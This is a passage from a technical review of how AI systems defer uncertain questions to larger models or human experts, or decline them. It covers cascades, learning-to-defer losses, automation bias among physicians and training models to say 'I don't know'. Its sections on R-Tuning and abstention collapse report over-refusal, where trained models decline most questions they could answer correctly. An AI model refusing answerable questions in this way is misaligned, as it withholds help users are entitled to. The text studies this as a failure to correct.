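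With real estimates, the results depended on what the system could check. On SWE-Bench, where models fix bugs in real software, cascade routing over ten models scored 54.1, compared with 40.5 for a random mix. The optimal cascade scored 53.2, so the freedom to choose the order of models added little. But the system could run each fix against the same tests used to grade it, which a user normally can't do. On a mixture of maths and programming questions, the system knew each question's type and had specialised models for both. The router and cascade routing tied at 58.2, and the threshold cascade scored 47.0.

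A hospital's situation would probably be closer to the last set of experiments, in which the estimates came from the token probabilities of Llama and Gemma models. In those experiments, cascade routing beat the next best strategy by only 0.1 to 1.3 points. A developer with similar estimates would probably gain more from a better confidence score than from a more flexible strategy.

### Rejecting at the first model

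A cascade that can reject questions usually does so at the last model, after running every model in the chain. Zellinger and colleagues tested letting earlier models reject questions too. Each model except the last has two thresholds. The system gives the model's answer if its score is above the higher threshold, defers to the next model if the score is between the two, and rejects the question if the score is below the lower one. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the hospital would defer a kidney verdict with a score of 0.62 to the larger model and reject one with a score of 0.20 without calling that model.

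Early rejection works because models tend to fail on the same questions, so the larger model often can't help with the ones the small model finds hardest. If a record has no baseline creatinine, for example, neither model can answer a question that depends on it. This overlap hurt the ordinary cascades in Bouchard's simulations, but with early rejection it saves calls to the larger model. However, early rejection loses a correct answer when the small model has overlooked a value that the larger one would find.

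Zellinger and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a large model that would reject 30% of questions. Suppose the small model rejects a fifth of those questions early, and the large model would also have rejected four in five of all the questions the small model rejects early. The small model then rejects 7.5% of all questions early, including 1.5% that the large model would have answered. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, total cost falls by 6.75% and the rejection rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

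The main experiment used 16 two-model cascades built from Llama 3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 models. It compared early rejection, where the first model can also reject questions, with rejection by the last model only. The loss is a weighted sum of errors, cost and rejections, averaged over many choices of weights. The table shows the average change from allowing early rejection.

| Questions | Loss | Errors | Cost | Rejections (percentage points) |
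|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | −1.2% | −6.8% | −4.1% | +3.7 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | −1.9% | −1.6% | −11.1% | +2.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | −3.2% | −3.2% | −15.2% | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | +2.0% | −1.4% | −7.5% | +2.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.7% | −2.4% | −19.7% | +2.5 |
| XSum (news summaries) | −7.3% | −14.6% | −20.3% | +11.0 |
| Average | −2.2% | −5.0% | −13.0% | +4.1 |

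Much of the average improvement came from the news summaries. Without them, the loss fell by only 1.2%. The benefit was largest when cost mattered and the penalty for rejecting a question was small. On the medical questions, early rejection mostly saved money and prevented few errors.

Early rejection raised the loss on trivia by 16.9% when GPT-4o Mini deferred to GPT-4o and by 10.0% when it deferred to Qwen2.5-72B. These two cascades account for most of the average increase on that set. On school maths, early rejection raised the loss by 11.8% for one pair of Qwen models. Setting the lower threshold to zero switches early rejection off, so a perfectly tuned cascade with early rejection could never do worse than one that rejects only at the end. The increases must therefore come from poorly chosen thresholds, and the researchers had only about 300 training questions for each cascade. A developer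 should check on separate questions that the extra threshold helps before using it. Early rejection also requires control over the inside of the cascade, whereas a developer can add a rejection threshold on the final answer to a system bought from someone else.

### Learning from disagreement

The trained deferral rules that Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed need questions with known answers. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) avoids that requirement by comparing the two models with each other. Its routing score is

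P(the strong model disagrees with the weak answer) − P(the strong model disagrees with itself).

The first term is high when the strong model would probably give a different answer from the weaker model. The second is high when the strong model's own answers vary between attempts, which makes its answer less likely to be an improvement.

Suppose the small kidney model answers "no", and the larger model answers "yes" in 80% of attempts and "no" in 20%. The larger model disagrees with the small model with probability 0.80, and two of its own attempts disagree with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.32. The score is the difference, 0.48, so the question is a good one to defer. If the larger model instead spread its answers evenly over all four possible verdicts, it would disagree with the small model 75% of the time and with itself 75% of the time, so the score would be zero. A score based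 only on disagreement with the small model would be almost the same for both questions, at 0.80 and 0.75.

The formula comes from the optimal deferral rule, which compares each model's chance of being right. Since the right answer is unknown, the method estimates these chances from how often the strong model gives each answer over repeated attempts. If s(y) is the share of attempts in which the strong model gives answer y, the small model's estimated chance of being right is s(its answer), and the strong model's is the sum of s(y)² over all answers. The routing score is the second estimate minus the first. The estimates are exact if the strong model gives each answer as often as that answer is correct. They can fail badly if the strong model keeps giving the same wrong answer, because the small model's correct answers then get high scores, which favour replacing them with the strong model's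 mistake.

Training the method involves sampling several answers to each question from both models and counting the disagreements. Two probes then learn to predict the two terms from the weak model's activations. In use, the system generates only one answer from the weak model and calls the strong model only if it defers.

The researchers compared this score with several others on maths, database queries and programming. The next table gives accuracy when each system sent 20% of questions to the strong model, after a single attempt by the weak one.

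| Routing score | MATH-500 (maths) | Spider (database queries) | AceCode (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 38.0% | 49.9% | 44.7% |
| Token entropy | 46.8% | 56.2% | 50.4% |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 46.0% | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Disagreement between the models | 46.4% | 60.5% | 51.8% |
| The same, minus self-disagreement | 51.3% | 60.8% | 51.9% |
| Perfect choice of questions | 57.8% | 69.8% | 64.6% |

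Subtracting self-disagreement helped a lot on maths, where Phi-3.5-mini deferred to GPT-4o-mini, but hardly at all on the other two datasets. The method also beat the probe trained on correct answers, but this doesn't show that labels are unnecessary, because that probe learned only whether the weak model was right. A probe trained with labels to predict the benefit of deferral would be a fairer comparison, but the evaluation didn't include one.

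On questions with short answers, agreement among repeated answers can work nearly as well as the disagreement score. With eight attempts per maths question, agreement reached 56.8%, compared with 57.5% for the disagreement score. On programming it reached only 49.4%, compared with 52.0%, because two correct programs can look quite different.

The lack of labels matters most for agents, which complete a task through a series of actions. It is often unclear whether a single action was right, since there can be several valid ways to do a task and a mistake may show up only many steps later. Checking whether two models would take the same action is much easier. The researchers therefore let the system defer individual steps instead of whole tasks. In the kidney audit, an agent could find the scan by itself and ask the larger model only which creatinine value to use as the baseline.

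In both agent tests, Qwen3-8B chose each action unless the system deferred that step to a stronger model. On BFCL, which tests the use of software functions, the stronger model was GPT-5-mini. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it was a model trained for that task. The training data included tasks in which the stronger model had already taken over some steps, so that the probes would work in the situations this creates. The system completed more tasks with the disagreement scores than with the best other score that needed no labels. Subtracting self-disagreement helped on WebShop but made no significant difference on BFCL, where GPT-5-mini did poorly. The WebShop result is stronger evidence because it comes from 500 test tasks, compared with 40 for BFCL.

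### The limit on any gain

Deferral can raise accuracy only on questions that the first model gets wrong and the expert gets right. If both are right or both are wrong, the call to the expert is wasted. If only the first model is right, deferral lowers accuracy. Even a perfect routing rule can therefore raise accuracy by at most the share of questions that only the expert gets right.

This limit was very tight in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*. The small model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, read reports of clinical trials and decided whether a treatment had significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. The author, Li, registered the deferral analysis in advance. The expert was Gemma 4 31B-it, which is much larger but had no training for this task. The two models answered the 1,218 test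 questions as follows.

| | Gemma right | Gemma wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 1,029 | 100 |
| Small model wrong | 37 | 52 |

The small model was right 92.69% of the time and Gemma 87.52%. A perfect rule would defer only the 37 questions in the lower left cell and raise accuracy to 95.73%. The next table shows what real rules achieved.

| Share deferred | Lowest top probability | Fitted rule | Random |
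|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.35% | 93.35% | 92.18% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.63% | 91.66% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 89.66% | 91.14% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 87.77% | 90.11% |

Deferral could fix the answers to only 37 test questions, which helps explain why the fitted rule did not detectably beat the top probability. Deferring the least confident 10% of answers produced eight more correct answers than the small model alone, but Li gives no confidence interval for that gain. This deferral would also raise the computing cost from about 30 cents to 54 cents per 1,000 questions.

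When more than 20% of questions were deferred, deferring those with the lowest confidence gave worse results than deferring at random. The two models' results differed by only two answers on the half of the questions where the small model was more confident, so nearly all of Gemma's disadvantage was in the other half, which a confidence threshold defers first. The small model's low confidence was a good guide to difficulty, but most of those questions were even harder for Gemma. Li had seen a similar pattern with an earlier version and decided before testing that the released model would defer nothing. Gemma answered without examples or step-by-step reasoning, so deferring to an expert that used them might have been worthwhile.

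In the disagreement study, a perfect rule could have added at least 26 percentage points on each of the three question sets, compared with 3 here. This may explain why the choice of routing score mattered so much more there.

A hospital can measure how much deferring could improve accuracy before building anything, by running both models on a few hundred labelled records and counting how often both are right, only the first model is right, only the expert is right, and neither is right. If the expert is more accurate overall, there is always some room for improvement, because its lead equals the share of questions only it gets right minus the share only the first model gets right. A less accurate expert may also help, but only if the system can find the few questions where it does better.

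### What commercial routers use

Some commercial products choose a model for the user, but their published descriptions don't list the model's confidence in its answer as a factor in that choice. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals that included measured correctness, which responses users preferred and when users switched models. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model, however difficult their questions were.

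OpenAI has since given much of this choice to users or to the models themselves. Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.1 still had a router, but that its fast model could also decide when to think before responding. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that a December 2025 update ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and those on the cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's current help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users choose how much the model thinks. Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT think longer automatically, but the page doesn't explain what triggers the longer thinking.

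GitHub's coding assistant Copilot also has an automatic mode, which picks from models by Anthropic and OpenAI. It chooses based on the complexity of the request and which models are available at that moment, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026).

Nearly everything these companies list is known before a model answers, so the products look like routers rather than cascades. Confidence may still play a part in ways the companies haven't described. For example, a router trained on measured correctness could learn to estimate how likely the fast model is to get a given kind of question right. But the companies don't describe a confidence score that customers can read or a threshold they can set, so a hospital that wants to defer kidney verdicts with confidence below 0.8 would have to build that step itself.

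## Passing questions to human experts

Few doctors or lawyers have time to answer thousands of test questions, so a system that defers to them usually has to learn from decisions they have already made. Experts also have limited time for the questions passed to them, disagree with one another and can be misled by the model's draft answer.

### Learning from past decisions

Mozannar and Sontag add one more output, "defer", to a classifier's list of possible answers. Each training example contains a case, the right answer and the expert's answer. If we simplify the kidney audit to a yes-or-no question, the model spreads its probability over "yes", "no" and "defer". The loss for one record is

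loss = −ln P(right answer) − e · ln P(defer),

where e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if the expert was wrong. The first term rewards the model for putting probability on the right answer. The second rewards it for putting probability on "defer", but only when the expert was right.

Suppose the right answer for a record is "no" and the doctor wrote "no", but the model gives 0.6 to "yes", 0.3 to "no" and 0.1 to "defer". The loss is 1.20 + 2.30, or 3.51. One training step (of size 0.5 on the model's raw scores) lowers "yes" to 0.39 and raises "no" to 0.43 and "defer" to 0.18, which reduces the loss to 2.57. If the doctor had also wrongly written "yes", the loss would be only 1.20, and the same step would make "defer" slightly less likely relative to "no".

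Over many similar records, the two terms balance when the model outputs p/(1 + q) for its best answer and q/(1 + q) for "defer", where p is the probability that this answer is right and q is the probability that the expert is right. When "no" is right for 60% of a group of records and the doctor is right on 90% of them, the model should give 0.32 to "no", 0.21 to "yes" and 0.47 to "defer". The largest output is "defer", so the doctor gets the case. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this deferral rule is optimal when there is no penalty for using the expert's time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed penalty for consulting the expert to the penalty for the expert's errors.

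Mozannar and Sontag also describe a version with a weight α on the first term for records the expert got right. Setting α below 1 shifts the model's training towards the records the expert gets wrong, but it also makes the model defer too often. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and the doctor 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated. With α at 0.5, the weight on the model's answer falls from 0.60 to 0.45. This is below the 0.50 weight on deferring, so the system defers to the doctor even though the doctor is less accurate.

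The method needs correct answers from a source other than the expert. If the hospital used the doctor's own verdicts as the correct answers, the doctor would appear to be right every time and the system would learn to defer every question to the doctor.

### Training the model and the rule together or separately

Joint training can help most when the model is too simple to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. No straight line can separate the larger group, but the expert is perfect on it. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and separates neither. With joint training, the system can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one, where a straight line works well.

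In the two-stage version, the model is already fixed and training produces only the deferral rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained small networks for cascades this way. This version is usually the only choice with a commercial language model, whose weights the hospital can't change. It also means that if the reviewing doctor leaves, the hospital has to retrain only the small rule, though it still needs records of the new doctor's decisions.

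### Several experts

When there are several experts, the classifier has one "defer" output for each, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* describes. The loss in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) has a separate term for each expert, and that term has less weight when the expert is costly or wrong.

Suppose a general doctor costs 0.03 per case and a kidney specialist costs 0.10, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. On routine records, the general doctor is right 90% of the time and the specialist 95%, so their expected costs are 0.13 and 0.15. On complicated records, they are right 70% and 90% of the time, so their expected costs are 0.33 and 0.20. The system should send routine records to the general doctor and complicated ones to the specialist.

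A trained rule may not learn to send complicated records to the specialist if those records are rare. If the general doctor is the better choice for 950 of 1,000 training records, a rule that always picks the general doctor is right 95% of the time and never uses the specialist. Cortes, Mao and colleagues address this problem for two-stage systems in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026).

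MILD treats choosing an expert as a separate classification problem. The rule scores every expert for each case, and training penalizes it unless the right expert's score beats the runner-up's by a margin set for that expert. Suppose the specialist is the right choice for a complicated record and leads by 1 point. There is no penalty if the specialist's margin is 1, but half the maximum penalty if it is 2. A larger margin for the specialist therefore keeps training focused on the few records where the specialist is the right choice. Repeating those records instead would train the rule on a distorted mix of cases.

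Cortes and colleagues tested MILD on four sets of images and on routing academic questions among language models. It sent more of the academic questions to models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters than the existing method did, which relied too heavily on an expensive generalist model. None of these tests involved human experts, whose accuracy may change with fatigue or practice.

### Experts with a queue

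Most deferral rules charge the same amount for every call to an expert. But if ten cases are already waiting for a doctor, an eleventh will wait longer and may delay the cases after it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this delay in the cost. At each step the system pays

- 1 for a wrong answer it gives by itself
- 0.25 for each question it defers
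- 0.03 for each question waiting in the queue.

In the paper's main experiments, one question arrives at each step, the experts finish a question with probability 0.35 per step, and the queue holds at most eight questions. The experts can therefore review at most about a third of the questions. The system should defer a question when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the review fee plus the cost of the extra waiting. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the last question of a run.

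| Questions already waiting | Cost of deferring one more | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

The thresholds are even lower earlier in the run, because each deferred question can also delay later ones. If there were no penalty for waiting, the threshold would be 75% regardless of queue length.

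The system must also learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It gets this information only when an expert reviews an answer, so it learns nothing from answers it accepts without review. If the first few reviews overstate the model's accuracy at some confidence level, the system may stop deferring answers at that level and never correct its estimate.

The method, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. The estimate starts at zero, so the system defers at first unless the queue is too long to justify it. In a run of 100,000 questions, if 80 of the first 100 reviewed answers at some level are right, the lower estimate is about 55%. If 800 of the first 1,000 are right, it is about 73%, which is above the highest threshold in the table, so the system stops deferring at that level.

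Saketos and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret, the extra loss compared with an ideal policy that knows every accuracy from the start. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions lead to about ten times the regret. If every accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in general.

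They simulated the queue with answers from two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and measured confidence by agreement among 20 answers. On maths questions, where agreement was a useful guide, a simple rule that treated the agreement score as the chance of being right did about as well as KL-PBD. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide. Even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 68%. On these questions, the simple rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD that did best in all six tests.

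The guarantee assumes that experts are always right and that the mix of questions stays the same. A hospital would have to correct for its doctors' errors, which could otherwise lead the system to accept wrong answers.

### Giving the expert guidance

Most deferral systems pass a case to an expert without comment. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built one that also gives the expert arguments for and against a diagnosis. It reads reports of spinal MRI scans and decides whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each of six levels of the lower spine. The researchers trained its language model, a 13-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 2, on answers from a 70-billion-parameter version, after removing those that contradicted the human labels.

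The system averages two predicted probabilities. The model writes one in its text, and a small classifier calculates the other from the model's internal activations, averaged over the output. If the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.80, the combined prediction is 0.70. Confidence is twice the combined prediction's distance from 0.5, here 2 × |0.70 − 0.5| = 0.40. The system defers the cases with the lowest confidence to human experts.

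The expert then sees the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and the written probability. In one example, the reason for the diagnosis was that the report described a compressed nerve root, and the reason against it was that the report never named the condition. The model gave a probability of 60%.

On 540 test cases, the F1 score was 0.88 for the written probability, 0.93 for the classifier and 0.94 for the two combined. The classifier's prediction was also much better than the written probability for choosing which cases to defer. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because about 95% of the labels are negative, so a system that always answered "no" would be right that often.

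The 20 participants in the pilot study were biomedical researchers, not spinal specialists. Each judged the 30 most uncertain cases, about 5% of the test set. They answered first and saw the guidance only if the model disagreed. All 20 were more accurate after guidance, and their average accuracy also exceeded the model's. They changed their answers more readily when the model was right than when it was wrong. This matters because when a participant and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right.

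The pilot doesn't show how much the written reasons contributed. Learning that the model disagreed might have been enough to make participants look again, and no comparison group received only that information. The design also couldn't correct mistakes that the participant and the model shared. A doctor who sees the guidance before forming an opinion may use it quite differently.

Strong and colleagues also changed how they measured calibration. With so few positive cases, nearly all the predicted probabilities fall in the lowest bin, which then dominates expected calibration error. Their imbalanced version gives each of M bins the weight

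(1 − γ) · (the bin's share of cases) + γ/M,

with γ at 0.3 and M at 10. Suppose 95% of predictions are in the lowest bin, where probability and outcome differ by 0.01, and the rest are spread over the other nine bins, where they differ by 0.20. The ordinary error is 0.02 and the imbalanced version is 0.07. For the tuned model's classifier, the reported values were 0.01 and 0.08. The new measure shows errors that the old one hides, but it gives extra weight to the bins with the fewest cases. The test set had only about 27 positive labels, so some of that 0.08 may be chance.

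### What happens to deferred cases

It is tempting to count every deferred case as solved. In the kidney audit, Chatrath and colleagues calculate reliability as

reliability = c · a + (1 − c) · h,

where c is the share of verdicts the system accepts, a is the accuracy of those verdicts and h is the share of deferred cases that the reviewers get right. No clinician reviewed the deferred cases in the study. The researchers assumed that h was 0.9, which also meant that no system could exceed 90% reliability, however good its confidence score. They then worked out the lowest h at which each system would still meet the 76% target.

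| System | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability if reviewers are right 90% of the time | Lowest reviewer accuracy that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| Opus 5 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |

If reviewers were right 88% of the time instead of 90%, GPT-5.6 Luna would no longer qualify, while Sonnet 5 would still qualify easily. Assuming a fixed 90% may also be too generous, because the system defers the cases it finds hard, and many of these will be hard for doctors too. A hospital should measure its reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases rather than on a typical sample.

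Doctors may also decline to judge an answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and nine language models to grade answers to 3,800 medical questions. Both groups could mark an answer as correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained.

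Gemini agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as an individual physician did, even though it didn't abstain. A system can't rely on such models to abstain when they are uncertain, so it needs a separate confidence score. The physicians themselves rated how hard the questions were, so the link between difficulty and abstention partly reflects what they felt able to judge.

A hospital therefore needs a plan for cases that its first reviewer can't settle. In the grading study, most questions went to two physicians, and one more physician rated the question if any answer lacked a majority. The extra rating settled 2,537 of the 2,770 unresolved answers (91.6%) and left 233 without a verdict.

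### When the draft answer misleads the doctor

A deferred case often reaches the doctor with the model's draft attached, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Qazi and colleagues measured this bias in a randomised trial published in NEJM AI in 2026. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model.

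*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial that took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports that the group given flawed suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower than the other group. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, gives the other group's score as 84.9%, which puts the group given flawed suggestions at about 71%.

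The 14-point gap is between physicians who received good advice and those who received bad advice. It doesn't measure how much the bad advice lowered scores compared with no advice, because the good advice may have raised the other group's score. The result is still a warning for deferral systems, because they send doctors the drafts most likely to be wrong. If reviewers in the kidney audit were right only 71% of the time, GPT-5.4 would miss the 76% target, but Sonnet 5 would still meet it.

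One safeguard is to hide the draft until the doctor has answered, as in the spinal pilot. Another is to show the doctor how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial of this idea with 72 physicians. The nudge combines the model's average accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, according to the trial's entry on DecenTrialz. The signal can only be as reliable as the confidence score behind it, and a reassuring colour on a wrong answer could make the doctor more likely to accept it.

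Neither safeguard helps with confident mistakes, which never reach the doctor. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from a medical question-answering system built on Qwen3-8B. When all eight answers to a US medical exam question agreed at the first attempt, they were wrong 13.4% of the time. A system that deferred only when answers disagreed would have returned all of those wrong answers.

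### Escalation in autonomous prescribing

Confident mistakes are most dangerous when the system acts without a doctor. Clinicians can catch an advisory system's errors because they make every decision, but an autonomous system may involve a clinician only when its own confidence is low. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI agent processes renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and a bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI systems qualify as prescribers. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Clinician's Veto* that such systems need a calibrated confidence threshold below which they stop and pass the case to a clinician.

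They also require the system to distinguish a case that is ambiguous for everyone from one that is unlike its training data, because the clinician needs different information in each. They require it to record the reasoning and confidence behind each decision too, so that investigators can assign responsibility if a patient is harmed.

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. Two-thirds (67.4%) said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without calibrated escalation. The respondents rated an agent with calibrated escalation as safer than one that never escalates (an average of 3.71 out of 5), and an agent with uncalibrated escalation as less safe (2.06). One possible reason is that unreliable escalation gives false reassurance.

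For an ambiguous case, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options. When the system had seen too few similar cases, 36.9% wanted the options, and 46.9% wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. Withholding the recommendation would also protect the clinician from automation bias when the draft has the least support.

Few respondents supported autonomous prescribing, even with escalation. Without clinician sign-off, 23.5% supported renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and support for new prescriptions never exceeded 5%. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and the survey measured opinions, not harm to patients. It is better evidence that clinicians would demand escalation than that escalation makes prescribing safe.

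Calibration alone is also not enough, because the score has to rank risky prescriptions below safe ones and the clinicians who receive the risky ones have to catch the errors.

The respondents didn't agree on who should set the threshold. Only 5.3% chose AI companies, while 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups. To judge whether Utah's pilot meets the standard, any of these three would need to know what triggers escalation, what share of renewals the pilot sends to clinicians, how often clinicians decide those cases correctly, and how many errors occur in the renewals that no clinician sees.

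## Declining to answer

When no expert is available, or none is likely to do better than the model, the system has to decline the question. A developer can train the model to write "I don't know", or let it answer every question and withhold the answers with low confidence scores.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (2023) uses ordinary fine-tuning to train a model to refuse questions. The developer first finds the training questions that the model gets wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method as replacing the target answers to those questions with a refusal. In the original experiments, on three open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the trained models were more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything. This is a weak test, because any filter that works better than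 chance would pass it.

Which questions a model learns to decline depends on how the developer decides what it doesn't know. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the label to "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong. A question that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of keeping its normal label, so the model still learns to answer questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Labels based on a single attempt can teach the model to decline questions that it usually gets right. If it gets a question right 60% of the time, there is a 40% chance that the label will be "I don't know".

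Refusals can also spread to questions the model could once answer. Wei and colleagues trained a model on factual questions and tested it on school maths. Before training, it got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right. Some of these refusals may have been justified rather than overly cautious, because the training seems to have damaged the model's maths. Fine-tuning on the correct factual answers alone, without any refusals, also cut maths accuracy, to 16.3%.

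Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. The model makes several attempts at each question. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A refusal therefore scores higher than a wrong answer in the same group. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above 0, so a refusal scores below average and becomes less likely.

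On CRAG, a set of factual questions supplied with search results, TruthRL cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version that gave declining the same reward as a wrong answer got more questions right (60.3%), but it almost never declined and got 39.5% wrong.

### Why training tends to fix the coverage

In principle, changing the reward for declining should change how often the model declines. If that reward is r, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 0.05 when r is −0.9, 0.5 when r is 0 and 0.75 when r is +0.5.

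Wei and colleagues got some control over coverage this way. On CRAG, coverage was 85% with a reward of −0.5 for declining, 76% with 0 and 66% with +0.5. Zhang and colleagues got much less control when they trained TruthRL with the same three rewards. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In a wider test with Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered nearly every question when the reward for declining was −1, the same as for an error. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, and raising the reward further to 0 made little difference.

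GRPO's scaling probably explains this jump. Suppose the model declines in four of five attempts and gives a wrong answer in the fifth. After scaling, the wrong answer counts as −2 and each refusal as +0.5, whether the original reward for declining was −0.9 or +0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between the two rewards. The pressure to decline disappears only when the reward for declining is −1, the same as for a wrong answer. The size of the reward still matters when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which may be why Wei and colleagues saw more variation.

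Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that once a model rarely answers a question, this scaling pushes it towards answering if it would be right more than half the time, however large the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 4.5 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 82% confident, but training with this scaling would lower that threshold to 50%.

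They also show how coverage can fall almost to zero. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, and the model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 20% on the hard half. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on the easy questions and loses 3.4 on the hard ones. The model should decline only the hard ones, but if both kinds share an internal tendency to answer, the large losses on hard questions reduce that tendency for easy ones too.

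Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this penalty is very slow to correct a model that has almost stopped answering. The effects of the penalty and the reward are both multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when a is 0.0001, so the model learns very slowly from either.

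Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions left out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Ordinary training may not fail this badly, because the researchers built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and the model chose whether to answer with its first token.

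*UCPO* (2026) describes a similar problem. When a model rarely gets questions right, its few right answers give a weak signal, while declining reliably scores better than a wrong answer. UCPO replaces the fixed reward for declining with one that adjusts during training. Che and colleagues instead propose taking the decision to decline out of training. The model answers every question and learns to report its confidence, and the operator applies a threshold afterwards. Their reward is like that of Damani and colleagues but puts more weight on being right. This training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and improved its accuracy and Brier score.

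### Better answers or better refusals

A model trained to decline may have a lower error rate because it answers more accurately, is better at choosing which questions to decline, or both. Zhang and colleagues used their formula for risk at matched coverage to separate answering ability (the net gain in right answers) from distinguishing ability (the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong).

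The tests ran Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without access to documents, on three sets of short factual questions: Natural Questions (real web searches), PopQA and TriviaQA. The outside threshold that matched TruthRL's distinguishing ability (84.64% against 84.29%) used semantic entropy, calculated from ten extra answers. Thresholds on P(True) and average token probability reached only 74.84% and 59.47%, respectively.

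TruthRL's only advantage over semantic entropy was that its answers were more accurate in all nine combinations, by an average of 5.07 points. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, for example, both methods answered 72.7% of the questions, but TruthRL had a selective risk of 16.2% and semantic entropy 22.1%. Semantic entropy was slightly better at choosing which answers to withhold, since 86.8% of those it withheld were wrong, compared with 86.2% for TruthRL.

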